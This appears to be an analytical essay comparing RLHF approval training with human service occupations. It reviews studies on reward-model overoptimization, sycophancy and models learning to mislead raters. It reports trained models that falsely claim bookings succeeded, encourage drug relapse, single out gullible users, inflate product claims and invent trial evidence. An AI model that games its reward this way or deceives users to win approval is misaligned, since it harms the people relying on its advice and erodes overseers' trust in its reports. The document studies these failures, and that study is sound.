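A simplified version shows how the share of reward that depends on approval affects quality. A tutor has ten hours a week. If he spends $q$ hours preparing useful exercises, he produces quality of $\sqrt{q}$. He spends the rest on being entertaining, which produces pleasing of $2\sqrt{10-q}$. The square roots mean that each extra hour adds less than the one before. Approval is again quality plus pleasing, and a share $w$ of his reward depends on approval while the rest depends on quality, so he maximizes

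$$\sqrt{q} + w \times 2\sqrt{10-q}$$

| Share of reward from approval | Hours on exercises | Quality | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Half | 5 | 2.24 | 6.71 |
| All | 2 | 1.41 | 7.07 |

Quality now falls as the pressure rises. The last step, from half to all, is a particularly bad tradeoff because it raises approval by 5 percent but lowers quality by 37 percent.

This result depends on the tutor's total hours staying fixed at ten. If the ratings led him to work twenty hours, and half his reward came from approval, he would spend ten hours on exercises, as many as he did without ratings. Rewarding approval therefore harms quality when pleasing people displaces good work, but may not when the reward makes people work more overall.

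A language model doesn't get tired, but users will read only so much, so a paragraph of encouragement can take the place of an objection. The penalty on distance from the starting model is another limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) imagines an AI that can adjust the quality of its replies, how often it games the score, and how badly. If it may not move any further from its starting point, it can make room for worse gaming by gaming less often or by lowering quality. The paper argues that once scores are high, making room by lowering quality raises the score much more than making room by gaming less often. It does not test this thought experiment.

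### Replies that score well by mistake

Quality can also fall because the rater or reward model makes errors. Suppose that in the first example, the reward model mistakenly gives a score of 100 to the one reply in 10,000 that contains an odd string of words. These replies are of average quality, so choosing one doesn't improve quality. The example is only slightly exaggerated, since Lambert lists repeated rare tokens (words or pieces of words) among the ways that models exploit reward models.

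| Replies to choose from | Chance that one contains the error | Quality without the error | Quality with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.2% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.29 | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.72 | 1.00 |

A developer who compared selecting from 4 replies with selecting from 16 would see quality improve and would almost certainly not encounter the error. With 10,000 replies, selection would usually pick the error. Light selection can therefore look safe even when heavy selection isn't, and experience with workers who try a few approaches may not apply to a process that tries thousands.

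Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that very strong selection ends up choosing replies no better than the starting model's when errors are independent and heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are fairly common. Quality can keep rising when independent errors have light tails, like those of a normal curve.

Independent errors can cancel the gains from training, but replies become worse than they were at the start only if high scores go with low quality. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may give them higher scores even where the extra words add nothing, and assistants trained on those scores can produce very long answers when people would prefer short ones.

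### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a language model is optimized against a learned reward. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and defined its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices, then optimized language models against the smaller ones. In typical runs, the true reward rose and then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, a pattern researchers call overoptimization.

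They measured distance from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one spread of replies differs from another. With $d$ as its square root, these curves fitted the true reward $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The second curve is for reinforcement learning, the method normally used in RLHF. In both curves, $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how quickly they turn into losses. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

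For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ is about 0.8 for 4 replies and 2.4 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their gains lasted longer. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

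An experiment by Gao and colleagues bears on whether more capable agents exploit their principals more. It compared two assistants, one five times the size of the other. The larger one started out better and gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, and the gap between its score and its true reward was about the same. This fits Hanson's doubt that smarter agents are worse. But the experiment covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that neither model was capable of actively manipulating the reward model. A model that was capable of it might break the pattern.

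### Whether the curves still hold

The general shape has held up better than any exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The best-of-$n$ type of curve fitted about equally well, so the data don't show which is right. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under best-of-$n$ and some similar methods, true reward can change direction at most once. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

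A fall isn't inevitable in practice. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found one on only some sets of problems. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as the number of sampled answers grew. These problems have correct answers, so the decline can't be a side effect of using one AI model to judge another.

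Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, had a language model write two stories for each prompt and trained it on an AI judge's choices between them. A larger judge, trained on stories ranked by Reddit votes, rated the results on a chess-style Elo scale. In one run the writer's rating peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. The judge used in that run had itself been trained, and it agreed with the larger judge on 83 percent of human-written stories. An off-the-shelf version of the same judge agreed on only 60 percent, yet the writer trained with it was rated 542 at step 460. Agreement with a good judge on existing work therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model will stay reliable once a writer is trained on its choices.

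More data lets selection go further before it does harm, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons used to train a reward model from 600 to 300,000, and searched among up to 8,192 replies. Their theory limits the improvement to roughly

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. If there are few comparisons, moving further from the starting model brings no more improvement and risks overoptimization. If data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 41 percent. The measured peaks closely followed the predicted dependence on $M$. Aouad and colleagues liken reward optimization to picking among draws from a normal curve with imperfect information, much as in the best-of-$n$ example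 above. They haven't tested the rule with human preferences, or by actually training an assistant.

### What restrains training

Developers restrain how far RLHF optimizes approval in several ways, and they have known for years that they need to. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" and wrote that RLHF can't run for too long because the model being trained learns to game the reward model.

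The best-known restraint is the penalty on distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without it. When they added it, training settled closer to the starting model, but the true reward at any given distance was no higher. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early, though they cautioned that this could depend on their settings.

A penalty also can't guarantee safety if errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that a model could then earn an enormous average score by producing a few extreme replies, while hardly moving from its starting point. They looked for such errors in two reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that would exploit one of the reward models. If 1 percent of the model's replies had used the best text they found, the model would have moved a long way from its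 starting point, but its average score would have risen by only 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two reward models, but the reassuring half of the theory assumes that errors are independent of quality, and real errors probably aren't.

How a developer sets the penalty matters too. In its first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek measured distance from a copy of the model that it updated to the latest version every 400 steps. This prevents sudden changes but lets small ones add up.

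Developers can also stop optimizing before quality falls. Lambert notes that the training score typically keeps climbing while other evaluations get worse, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop. Khalaf and colleagues developed a method that finds the best stopping point for best-of-$n$, but it requires a sample of replies with known true rewards. A company that decides when to stop by asking users whether they like its assistant would still be relying on approval.

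Fresh feedback helps because people can mark down replies that the old reward model overrated. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the true reward. Going from four rounds to sixteen therefore adds only as much as going from one to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining reward models slows overoptimization but helps less each time. Fresh feedback can't correct an error that the raters share, since they will make it again.

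Another approach is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the reward model's scores. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, this removed the fall in accuracy, and results kept improving as the number of answers grew.

The most direct way to limit how much training optimizes approval is to reward something else. DeepSeek used only automatic checks to reward mathematics and code, because it had found that large-scale training can exploit reward models. It also kept the preference stage short, because it found that more steps might lead to gaming of the reward.

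### The closest occupation for each method

Best-of-$n$ with a few replies closely resembles headline testing if we compare only how strongly each optimizes for approval. Methods that repeatedly generate two replies and train on the preferred one also resemble headline testing, except that each comparison changes the model as well as selecting a reply.

A long RLHF run with a weak penalty and a fixed reward model optimizes approval more than any of the four human jobs does. It is like a headline tester who runs hundreds of thousands of tests on the same panel of readers and learns all their quirks. A short run with a strong penalty is more like a salesman in his first weeks on commission, whose whole reward depends on the customer's response but who has had little time to change his habits.

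Training that mixes a little approval with many other signals is closer to medicine or teaching, where ratings are a small part of what matters. DeepSeek's model fits this pattern overall, although it received feedback far faster than any lecturer does.

But the overall share of reward that depends on approval can mislead, because the share can differ between kinds of question. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded mathematics with automatic checks and general requests with reward models. An assistant trained this way may resemble a lecturer with an external examiner when a student asks about algebra. It may be closer to the headline tester when an owner asks whether her twelve-seat café will survive, since no program can check the answer.

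## Whether the person who approves can judge quality

The café owner can't check the answer either, at least on the day she asks. If she could, she would notice flattery and mark the reply down. How badly approval training goes wrong may therefore depend as much on what the rater can check as on how strongly the training rewards her approval.

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods in 1973. A buyer can't judge the quality of a credence good even after using it, usually because the seller knows better than she does what she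 needed. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, give the example of a broken cooler in a car. If the mechanic replaces it, the driver can see that the leak has stopped, but she doesn't know that a new gasket would have been enough.

Customers can judge quality more easily in some service occupations and persuasion industries than in others. Surgery and financial advice are both credence goods, whose quality is hard for the customer to judge even afterwards. But a listener knows whether a joke is funny, and a traveller can read the new time on her ticket after an airline clerk rebooks her flight. If a worker's honesty depends mainly on what the customer can check, a surgeon should behave more like a financial adviser than like an airline clerk.

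### What keeps a mechanic honest

A mechanic can cheat by doing too little, by doing too much, or by doing a small job and billing for a large one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, show that competition alone can keep him honest under three conditions:

- Customers are alike. They are equally likely to have a serious problem, and a solution is worth the same to each of them.
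- Both sides commit themselves. The seller keeps to his posted prices, and the customer accepts whatever he recommends once he has made a diagnosis.
- The customer has at least one of two protections. Under liability, the seller can't get away with a cheap repair that leaves a serious problem unsolved. Under verifiability, she can see which repair he did, so he can't bill her for another.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) has figures that show how this works. Half of customers have a minor problem, which costs the seller 2 to fix, and half have a serious one, which costs 6. A solution is worth 10 to the customer, and she gets 1.6 if she doesn't go to a seller. The table gives the theory's predictions for self-interested sellers who compete on price.

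| Protection | Price of minor and serious repair | Customer's average gain | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, whatever he does | 2 | 1 |
| Verifiability | 3 and 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Liability | 5 for either | 5 | 1 |

Without protection, the seller does the cheap repair every time. Customers expect this and won't pay more than 3. Half of them go home with the problem unsolved. With verifiability, customers avoid any seller who makes more profit on one repair than on the other, because they can guess which one he will recommend. The seller who survives charges 3 for one repair and 7 for the other, and makes a profit of 1 either way. With liability, competition leads to a single price, so the seller gains nothing by calling a minor problem serious.

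Under either protection, the seller has no financial reason to prefer one diagnosis to the other. RLHF doesn't ensure the same neutrality in the assistant. If the café owner can't tell whether twelve seats are enough, she will probably rate "yes" above "no", so the assistant gets a higher reward for "yes" whether or not it is true.

The other conditions apply to assistants to varying degrees. Users are not alike; for example, a nurse and a worried parent may ask about the same dose. Commitment matters less because users can easily get a second opinion from another assistant. But if developers trained both assistants on the same kind of approval, the second may repeat the first one's flattery.

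People don't follow the theory exactly. In a laboratory experiment with 936 participants, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009) found that liability made markets much more efficient, but verifiability made only a minor difference. Letting sellers build a reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient. This suggests that showing users what an AI assistant did may help less than rewarding the assistant only when the problem goes away.

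Erlei and Meub ran the same kind of market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing both sellers and customers. Sellers told to serve themselves tried to cheat whenever the rules let them, and so did sellers who weren't told whose interests to serve. In single-round markets, instructions to care about fairness or everyone's total gain almost eliminated cheating. Over 16 rounds, customers looked mainly at prices and ignored what a seller stood to gain from each repair, and verifiability did no better than having no protection. The seller's stated goal mattered most, which is encouraging for developers who rely on written principles. But the models were playing a game with stated payoffs and had not been trained on their customers' approval.

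### Strangers in Athens

Taxi rides are a cleaner test than most jobs because a researcher can change what the passenger seems to know and keep everything else the same. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues did this in Athens in *What Drives Taxi Drivers* (2013). Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that about 45 percent of the drivers took at least a short detour, and 11 percent charged more than the correct price for the distance they drove.

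Taxi drivers cheated more on whatever the passenger couldn't check, according to *What Drives Taxi Drivers*. Passengers who seemed not to know the best route got significantly longer detours, and those who seemed not to know the local tariffs were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill. Whether passengers seemed rich or poor appeared to make no difference. The drivers all had the same job with the same pay, so occupation can't explain the variation.

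Doctors and dentists sometimes overtreat patients too. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues in which one patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists. Fifty of them, or 28 percent, recommended treatment, more often when the patient seemed to have lower social and economic status. An older Swiss study, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite, found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This is weaker evidence than the dentist experiment, because doctors' families may also be healthier or warier of surgery.

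The dentists, who were professionals in a service occupation, are evidence against the hope that service workers seldom deceive the people they serve. Telling someone with healthy teeth that he needs a filling is the fourth degree of gaming if the dentist knows better. Some dentists may have made an honest mistake, although the researchers counted every such recommendation as fraud. Dentists also earn money from fillings, while an assistant trained on approval gains from recommending treatment only if the patient likes to hear it, so we can't use the 28 percent to estimate how often assistants will deceive. The pattern in the taxis is more likely to carry over, because an assistant can often tell from a question how much the user knows. If beginners reward an answer that experts would reject, training could teach the assistant to give beginners that answer.

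### Raters who see only part of the work

An AI's raters often see a reply without seeing how the AI produced it. In Filan's podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, the AI safety researcher Scott Emmons illustrates what this can lead to with a story from his childhood, when he had to clean the house but wanted to play. He swept dirt under the sofa, so his parents thought the house was cleaner than it was. He also carried the broom through the living room whenever he could so that they would see him working, although this took longer and got in the way of the television.

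Emmons and his colleagues call the first trick deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They proved that if training fits an AI perfectly to what its raters believe, and the result is not what would be best for them, the AI must be doing at least one of the two. Overjustification deceives no one, but it makes the work worse, for example by listing twelve sources when the user only wanted a phone number.

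Raters don't have to miss everything for deception to pay. A participant in the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* points out that feedback discourages the misrepresentations that raters catch and reinforces those they miss. Suppose a false claim gains $g$ points of approval when the rater believes it and loses $c$ points when she catches it. If she catches a share $p$ of false claims, making one raises approval on average when

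$$p < \frac{g}{g + c}$$

If getting caught costs four times as much as being believed gains, false claims pay whenever raters catch fewer than one in five.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people catch a model's wrong answers before and after the model is trained on human approval. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

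The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one built from general preferences between chatbot replies and one built for the task. They had too few human judgements to build a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, which resembled the tests students wrote. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

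| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. With the general reward model, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 53 to 30 percent. If getting caught lost as much approval as being believed gained, bluffing would have reduced approval on average before training and increased it afterwards. So training can lower $p$.

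The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. The trained model's wrong answers were harder to catch. It invented or selected evidence that people found convincing, and its arguments had fewer contradictions. Its programs were more tangled, so evaluators relied on their own few tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

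### A flaw in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for these experiments and found that the training program cut each story to less than an eighth of the length the model could read. This left too little information to answer about 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. Training could therefore teach the model to sound convincing but not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

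They then repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both that model and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose, unlike in their rerun of the original set-up.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that people with limited time can't check a long document either, so hiding the story from the reward model imitates real supervision. They add that training software commonly cuts long texts. A reader objected that the original paper had presented its set-up as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for approval creates an incentive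 to mislead, but they think the published effects are probably much too large. They found that the programming model's training had also cut off about a third of the problems, but they didn't retrain that model, repeat the human study or test the other reading reward model.

The corrected experiment supports the economists' view that checking matters. Once the reward model had access to the story, giving a correct answer was a good way to raise the score, and training on approval made the model more accurate. When neither side had access to it, training hardly improved the newer model's accuracy but didn't reduce it. The original study is still evidence that people can become worse at spotting wrong answers from a trained model. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that knows the truth when the user doesn't, such as one that can work out that twelve seats won't serve 300 customers.

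### Rating advice after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied that situation in *RLHS*. Their shopping assistant could see the features of three products, such as a television's resolution, while the customer had to ask. They trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater had learned how the purchase turned out. The later ratings in effect turned a purchase made on trust into an experience good. A language model stood in for the raters during training and also simulated the outcomes.

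Two hundred people then used one version or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, rated the assistant again, and chose to keep or return their purchase.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
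| Rating after the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer the better assistant. The assistant trained on immediate ratings had learned to exaggerate good features and play down bad ones. In one test, a related model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. This is the fourth degree of gaming, even though the shopping assistant earned no commission.

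Rating after the outcome works like a liability rule, because the assistant does well only if the customer's problem is solved. Liang and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate simulation helps, because exaggerating can't improve a simulated outcome that doesn't depend on what the assistant said. But a simulation that wrongly predicted success for twelve-seat cafés would still reward encouragement. It is also much easier to check whether a television has 8K resolution than to predict whether a café will survive.

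Another option is to help raters while they judge. Wen and colleagues list several ways other researchers have used AI to do this: splitting a task into smaller parts, writing tests for a program, criticizing an answer, and having two models debate it. They note that most of this work hasn't tested the help on subtle, misleading errors, although a 2022 study of AI critiques by Saunders and colleagues did. Help that catches obvious mistakes might catch few of the mistakes that training makes more convincing.

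### Which tasks users can check

If checking matters this much, the best human precedent for an assistant depends on the request. The table lists some common requests, from easiest to hardest to check. The precedents are judgements based on the evidence about each occupation.

| Request | What the user can check | What she usually can't | Closer precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a joke | Whether it makes her laugh | Very little | Entertainer |
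| Write code and run it | Whether it runs and passes her tests | Rare failures, security holes | Computer repairer |
| Give feedback on a draft | Whether each comment fits the text | Whether the overall verdict is right | Lecturer whom students rate before the exam |
| Give medical advice | Sometimes, whether she gets better | Whether the advice was the reason | Doctor whom she sees only once |
| Give relationship advice | Whether it sounds understanding | Whether another choice would have been better | Insurance agent who agrees with customers' mistakes |

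Code is the easiest output to judge for a user who can run it and knows what it should do. If it crashes, a persuasive explanation won't earn it a good rating. But the students in Wen's study accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs, so code can be close to a credence good for someone with little time. Customers can also judge only part of a computer repair. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe field experiments in Austria and Germany in which repair shops mostly overcharged for working time, which customers couldn't observe. Some also replaced parts unnecessarily.

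A writer who asks an AI assistant for feedback can see whether a comment on one paragraph is fair, but she may not learn whether the whole draft is good until an editor or examiner reads it. She rates the feedback before then, as students in Milan rated their teachers before the exam. An assistant trained on such ratings should therefore be more reliable when it comments on particular lines than when it praises the whole draft.

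Medical advice is harder to judge because many illnesses get better on their own, so a patient may credit useless advice with her recovery. An assistant's mistakes are likely to lean towards what the patient hopes for, which might be a scan for one person and reassurance for another.

A user who asks for relationship advice supplies all the evidence and often makes her own opinion clear. If she leaves her husband, she never finds out what would have happened had she stayed. Like the insurance agents, an assistant would tend to agree with her and recommend the choice she already favors.

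A single reply can also mix claims that are easy to check with claims that are hard to check. If the assistant tells the café owner that serving 300 customers a day in twelve seats means filling every seat 25 times, she can check that with a pencil, but she can't check a claim that the concept has real potential. Training on her approval could favour claims she can't check, even without making the assistant say anything false, because no one can show that they are wrong.

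## Experiments that train language models on approval in different roles

Researchers can give a language model a job, train it on the reactions of customers or patients, and count how often it misleads them. This makes comparing occupations much less of a guess, because the worker is a language model in every case. But in nearly all of these experiments, other language models play the customers and patients, so how far the results apply to real assistants depends on whether human raters reward the same behavior as these models do.

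### What human raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the reply they preferred. They had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. They then fitted the formula that reward models use, with a weighted sum of the features in place of the gap in scores:

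$$\alpha_1\phi_1 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\phi_{23}$$

Each $\phi$ is 1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each $\alpha$ is the weight people seem to give that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of approval in this dataset. Truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred, other things being equal. Both effects were modest, since no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Agreement and truth conflict only when the user is wrong.

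Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote replies that either corrected the user or convincingly agreed. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time. Human raters also mostly preferred explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This preference for explained corrections is a little like that of the patients who accepted a refusal if the doctor took their worries seriously.

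Some kinds of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning on such preferences, but using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies reduced others. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

The same study also included a version of the café test that changed only what the asker hoped to hear. Five approval-trained assistants commented on arguments, poems and mathematics solutions. They were more positive when the user said they liked or had written the text, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. Those assistants date from 2023 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current models.

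### Helping roles with users who are easy to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained assistants based on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to these users, and training then made the best-rated conversations more likely and the worst-rated less likely. The updated model was used in the next round.

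The assistant had one of four jobs, three of which involved helping someone with a personal problem or a practical task:

- In therapy-style conversations, users described a harmful temptation and rated the assistant well if it encouraged them. The trained model told a chef with a history of heroin overdose that a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea.
- In booking conversations, the reservation system failed but the user couldn't see the error. The trained model often claimed that the booking had succeeded.
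- In conversations about a risky decision, users who took the risk had a good time and then gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the dangers. It encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that stops his body rejecting the organ.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever the user seemed to believe, including that violence is necessary.

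The original model had almost always behaved well, except in some of its advice on risky decisions. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Omitting the dangers is the third degree of gaming when it leaves the patient with worse advice, and falsely reporting a booking is the fourth. An honest booking clerk would have mentioned the error, but doing so tended to earn a bad rating in this simulation.

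Most people seeking help with an addiction probably don't want encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users rewarding such encouragement. The assistant could read notes on each user's past conversations, which described some users as gullible and others as independent. It learned to harm the gullible users and treat the rest properly. When a user named Mateo admitted to shouting at his staff and wife, the assistant praised him for facing his anger if the notes made him look independent. If they made him look gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

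The Athens taxi drivers behaved similarly, taking longer detours with passengers who didn't know the route. The notes made vulnerable users unusually easy to identify. In further runs with half the users vulnerable, the model could also learn to distinguish them from other users by slight differences in how they wrote, though it had more trouble doing so in some runs.

The problem is harder to detect when the model targets only vulnerable users. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. An average over all users would reassure the developer even though a few users got terrible advice.

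These results show what training does when some raters reward harm, but they can't tell us how many real users reward it, because the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what the simulated users rewarded.

### Pitches, speeches and posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches for electronics, speeches for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to be compelling but to stay faithful to the product description, candidate's biography or news article.

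A model wrote two messages about each product, candidate or story, and 20 simulated people chose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated all 20 from character descriptions, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning messages. A second method also taught it to predict the audience's comments on both messages. GPT-4o then checked new messages for five kinds of bad behaviour.

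| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
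| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The paper's summary reports a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media, which is a more dramatic way of describing Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts. The summary omits that Llama's disinformation fell by 28.9 percent under the same training.

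The summary also pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The "increase in sales" means that the trained model won 56.3 percent of contests against the original, compared with the 50 percent expected from an even match. For elections, the summary combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

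Misrepresentation explains little of the success in sales. With the second method, Llama won 5.9 points more than an even share of contests, while misrepresentation rose by about 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, the increase would account for only about 0.3 of the 5.9 points. Unless the checker missed a lot of misrepresentation, most of the gain came from pitches that were more attractive but no less accurate, which is at worst the second degree of gaming. On social media, by the same calculation, disinformation could explain up to 3.1 of Qwen's 7.5 points.

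In the sales experiment, training Qwen on winning pitches raised its rate of misrepresentation by more than half but its share of wins by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The messages covered 1,024 products, so misleading pitches rose from about 9 to about 15, and chance may explain part of the increase.

El and Zou repeated their experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation again rose, by an average of 18 percent, and populist language by 19 percent. Election disinformation no longer rose on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. With this audience, Qwen trained on winners won 4 points more than an even share of sales contests, yet its misrepresentation rose by only 8.5 percent.

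The measure of disinformation is also rough. It counts any quantitative claim that does not appear in the source, so it would flag a correct figure the model added but miss an invented quotation. One post it flagged raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. In another example, a sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Such statements can mislead people even without any intent to deceive.

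In one check, real people compared pitches that Llama wrote before and after training. They chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, close to the result with simulated customers. The 38 people each answered up to 25 questions, so their choices weren't fully independent and the result is less certain than 925 separate opinions would be. The check didn't cover speeches or posts, and it didn't test whether the pitches misled anyone.

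### Inventing evidence for a juror

Another experiment gave models much more to gain from inventing facts. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models as prosecutors in 1,121 historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Any specific fact not on the list was invented, so another model could count fabrications by comparing the prosecutor's speeches with the list.

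The reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's belief:

$$\text{reward} = \text{final probability of guilt} - \text{initial probability of guilt}$$

A neutral juror initially put the probability of guilt at 50 percent. A stubborn juror started at 10 percent and had instructions to demand overwhelming proof. The smaller model, which has 4 billion parameters, raised the stubborn juror's estimate by 49 points before training and by 86 points after 100 training steps.

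Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about 1 to more than 6 per trial. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub, although all the trials in the collection took place before 1914.

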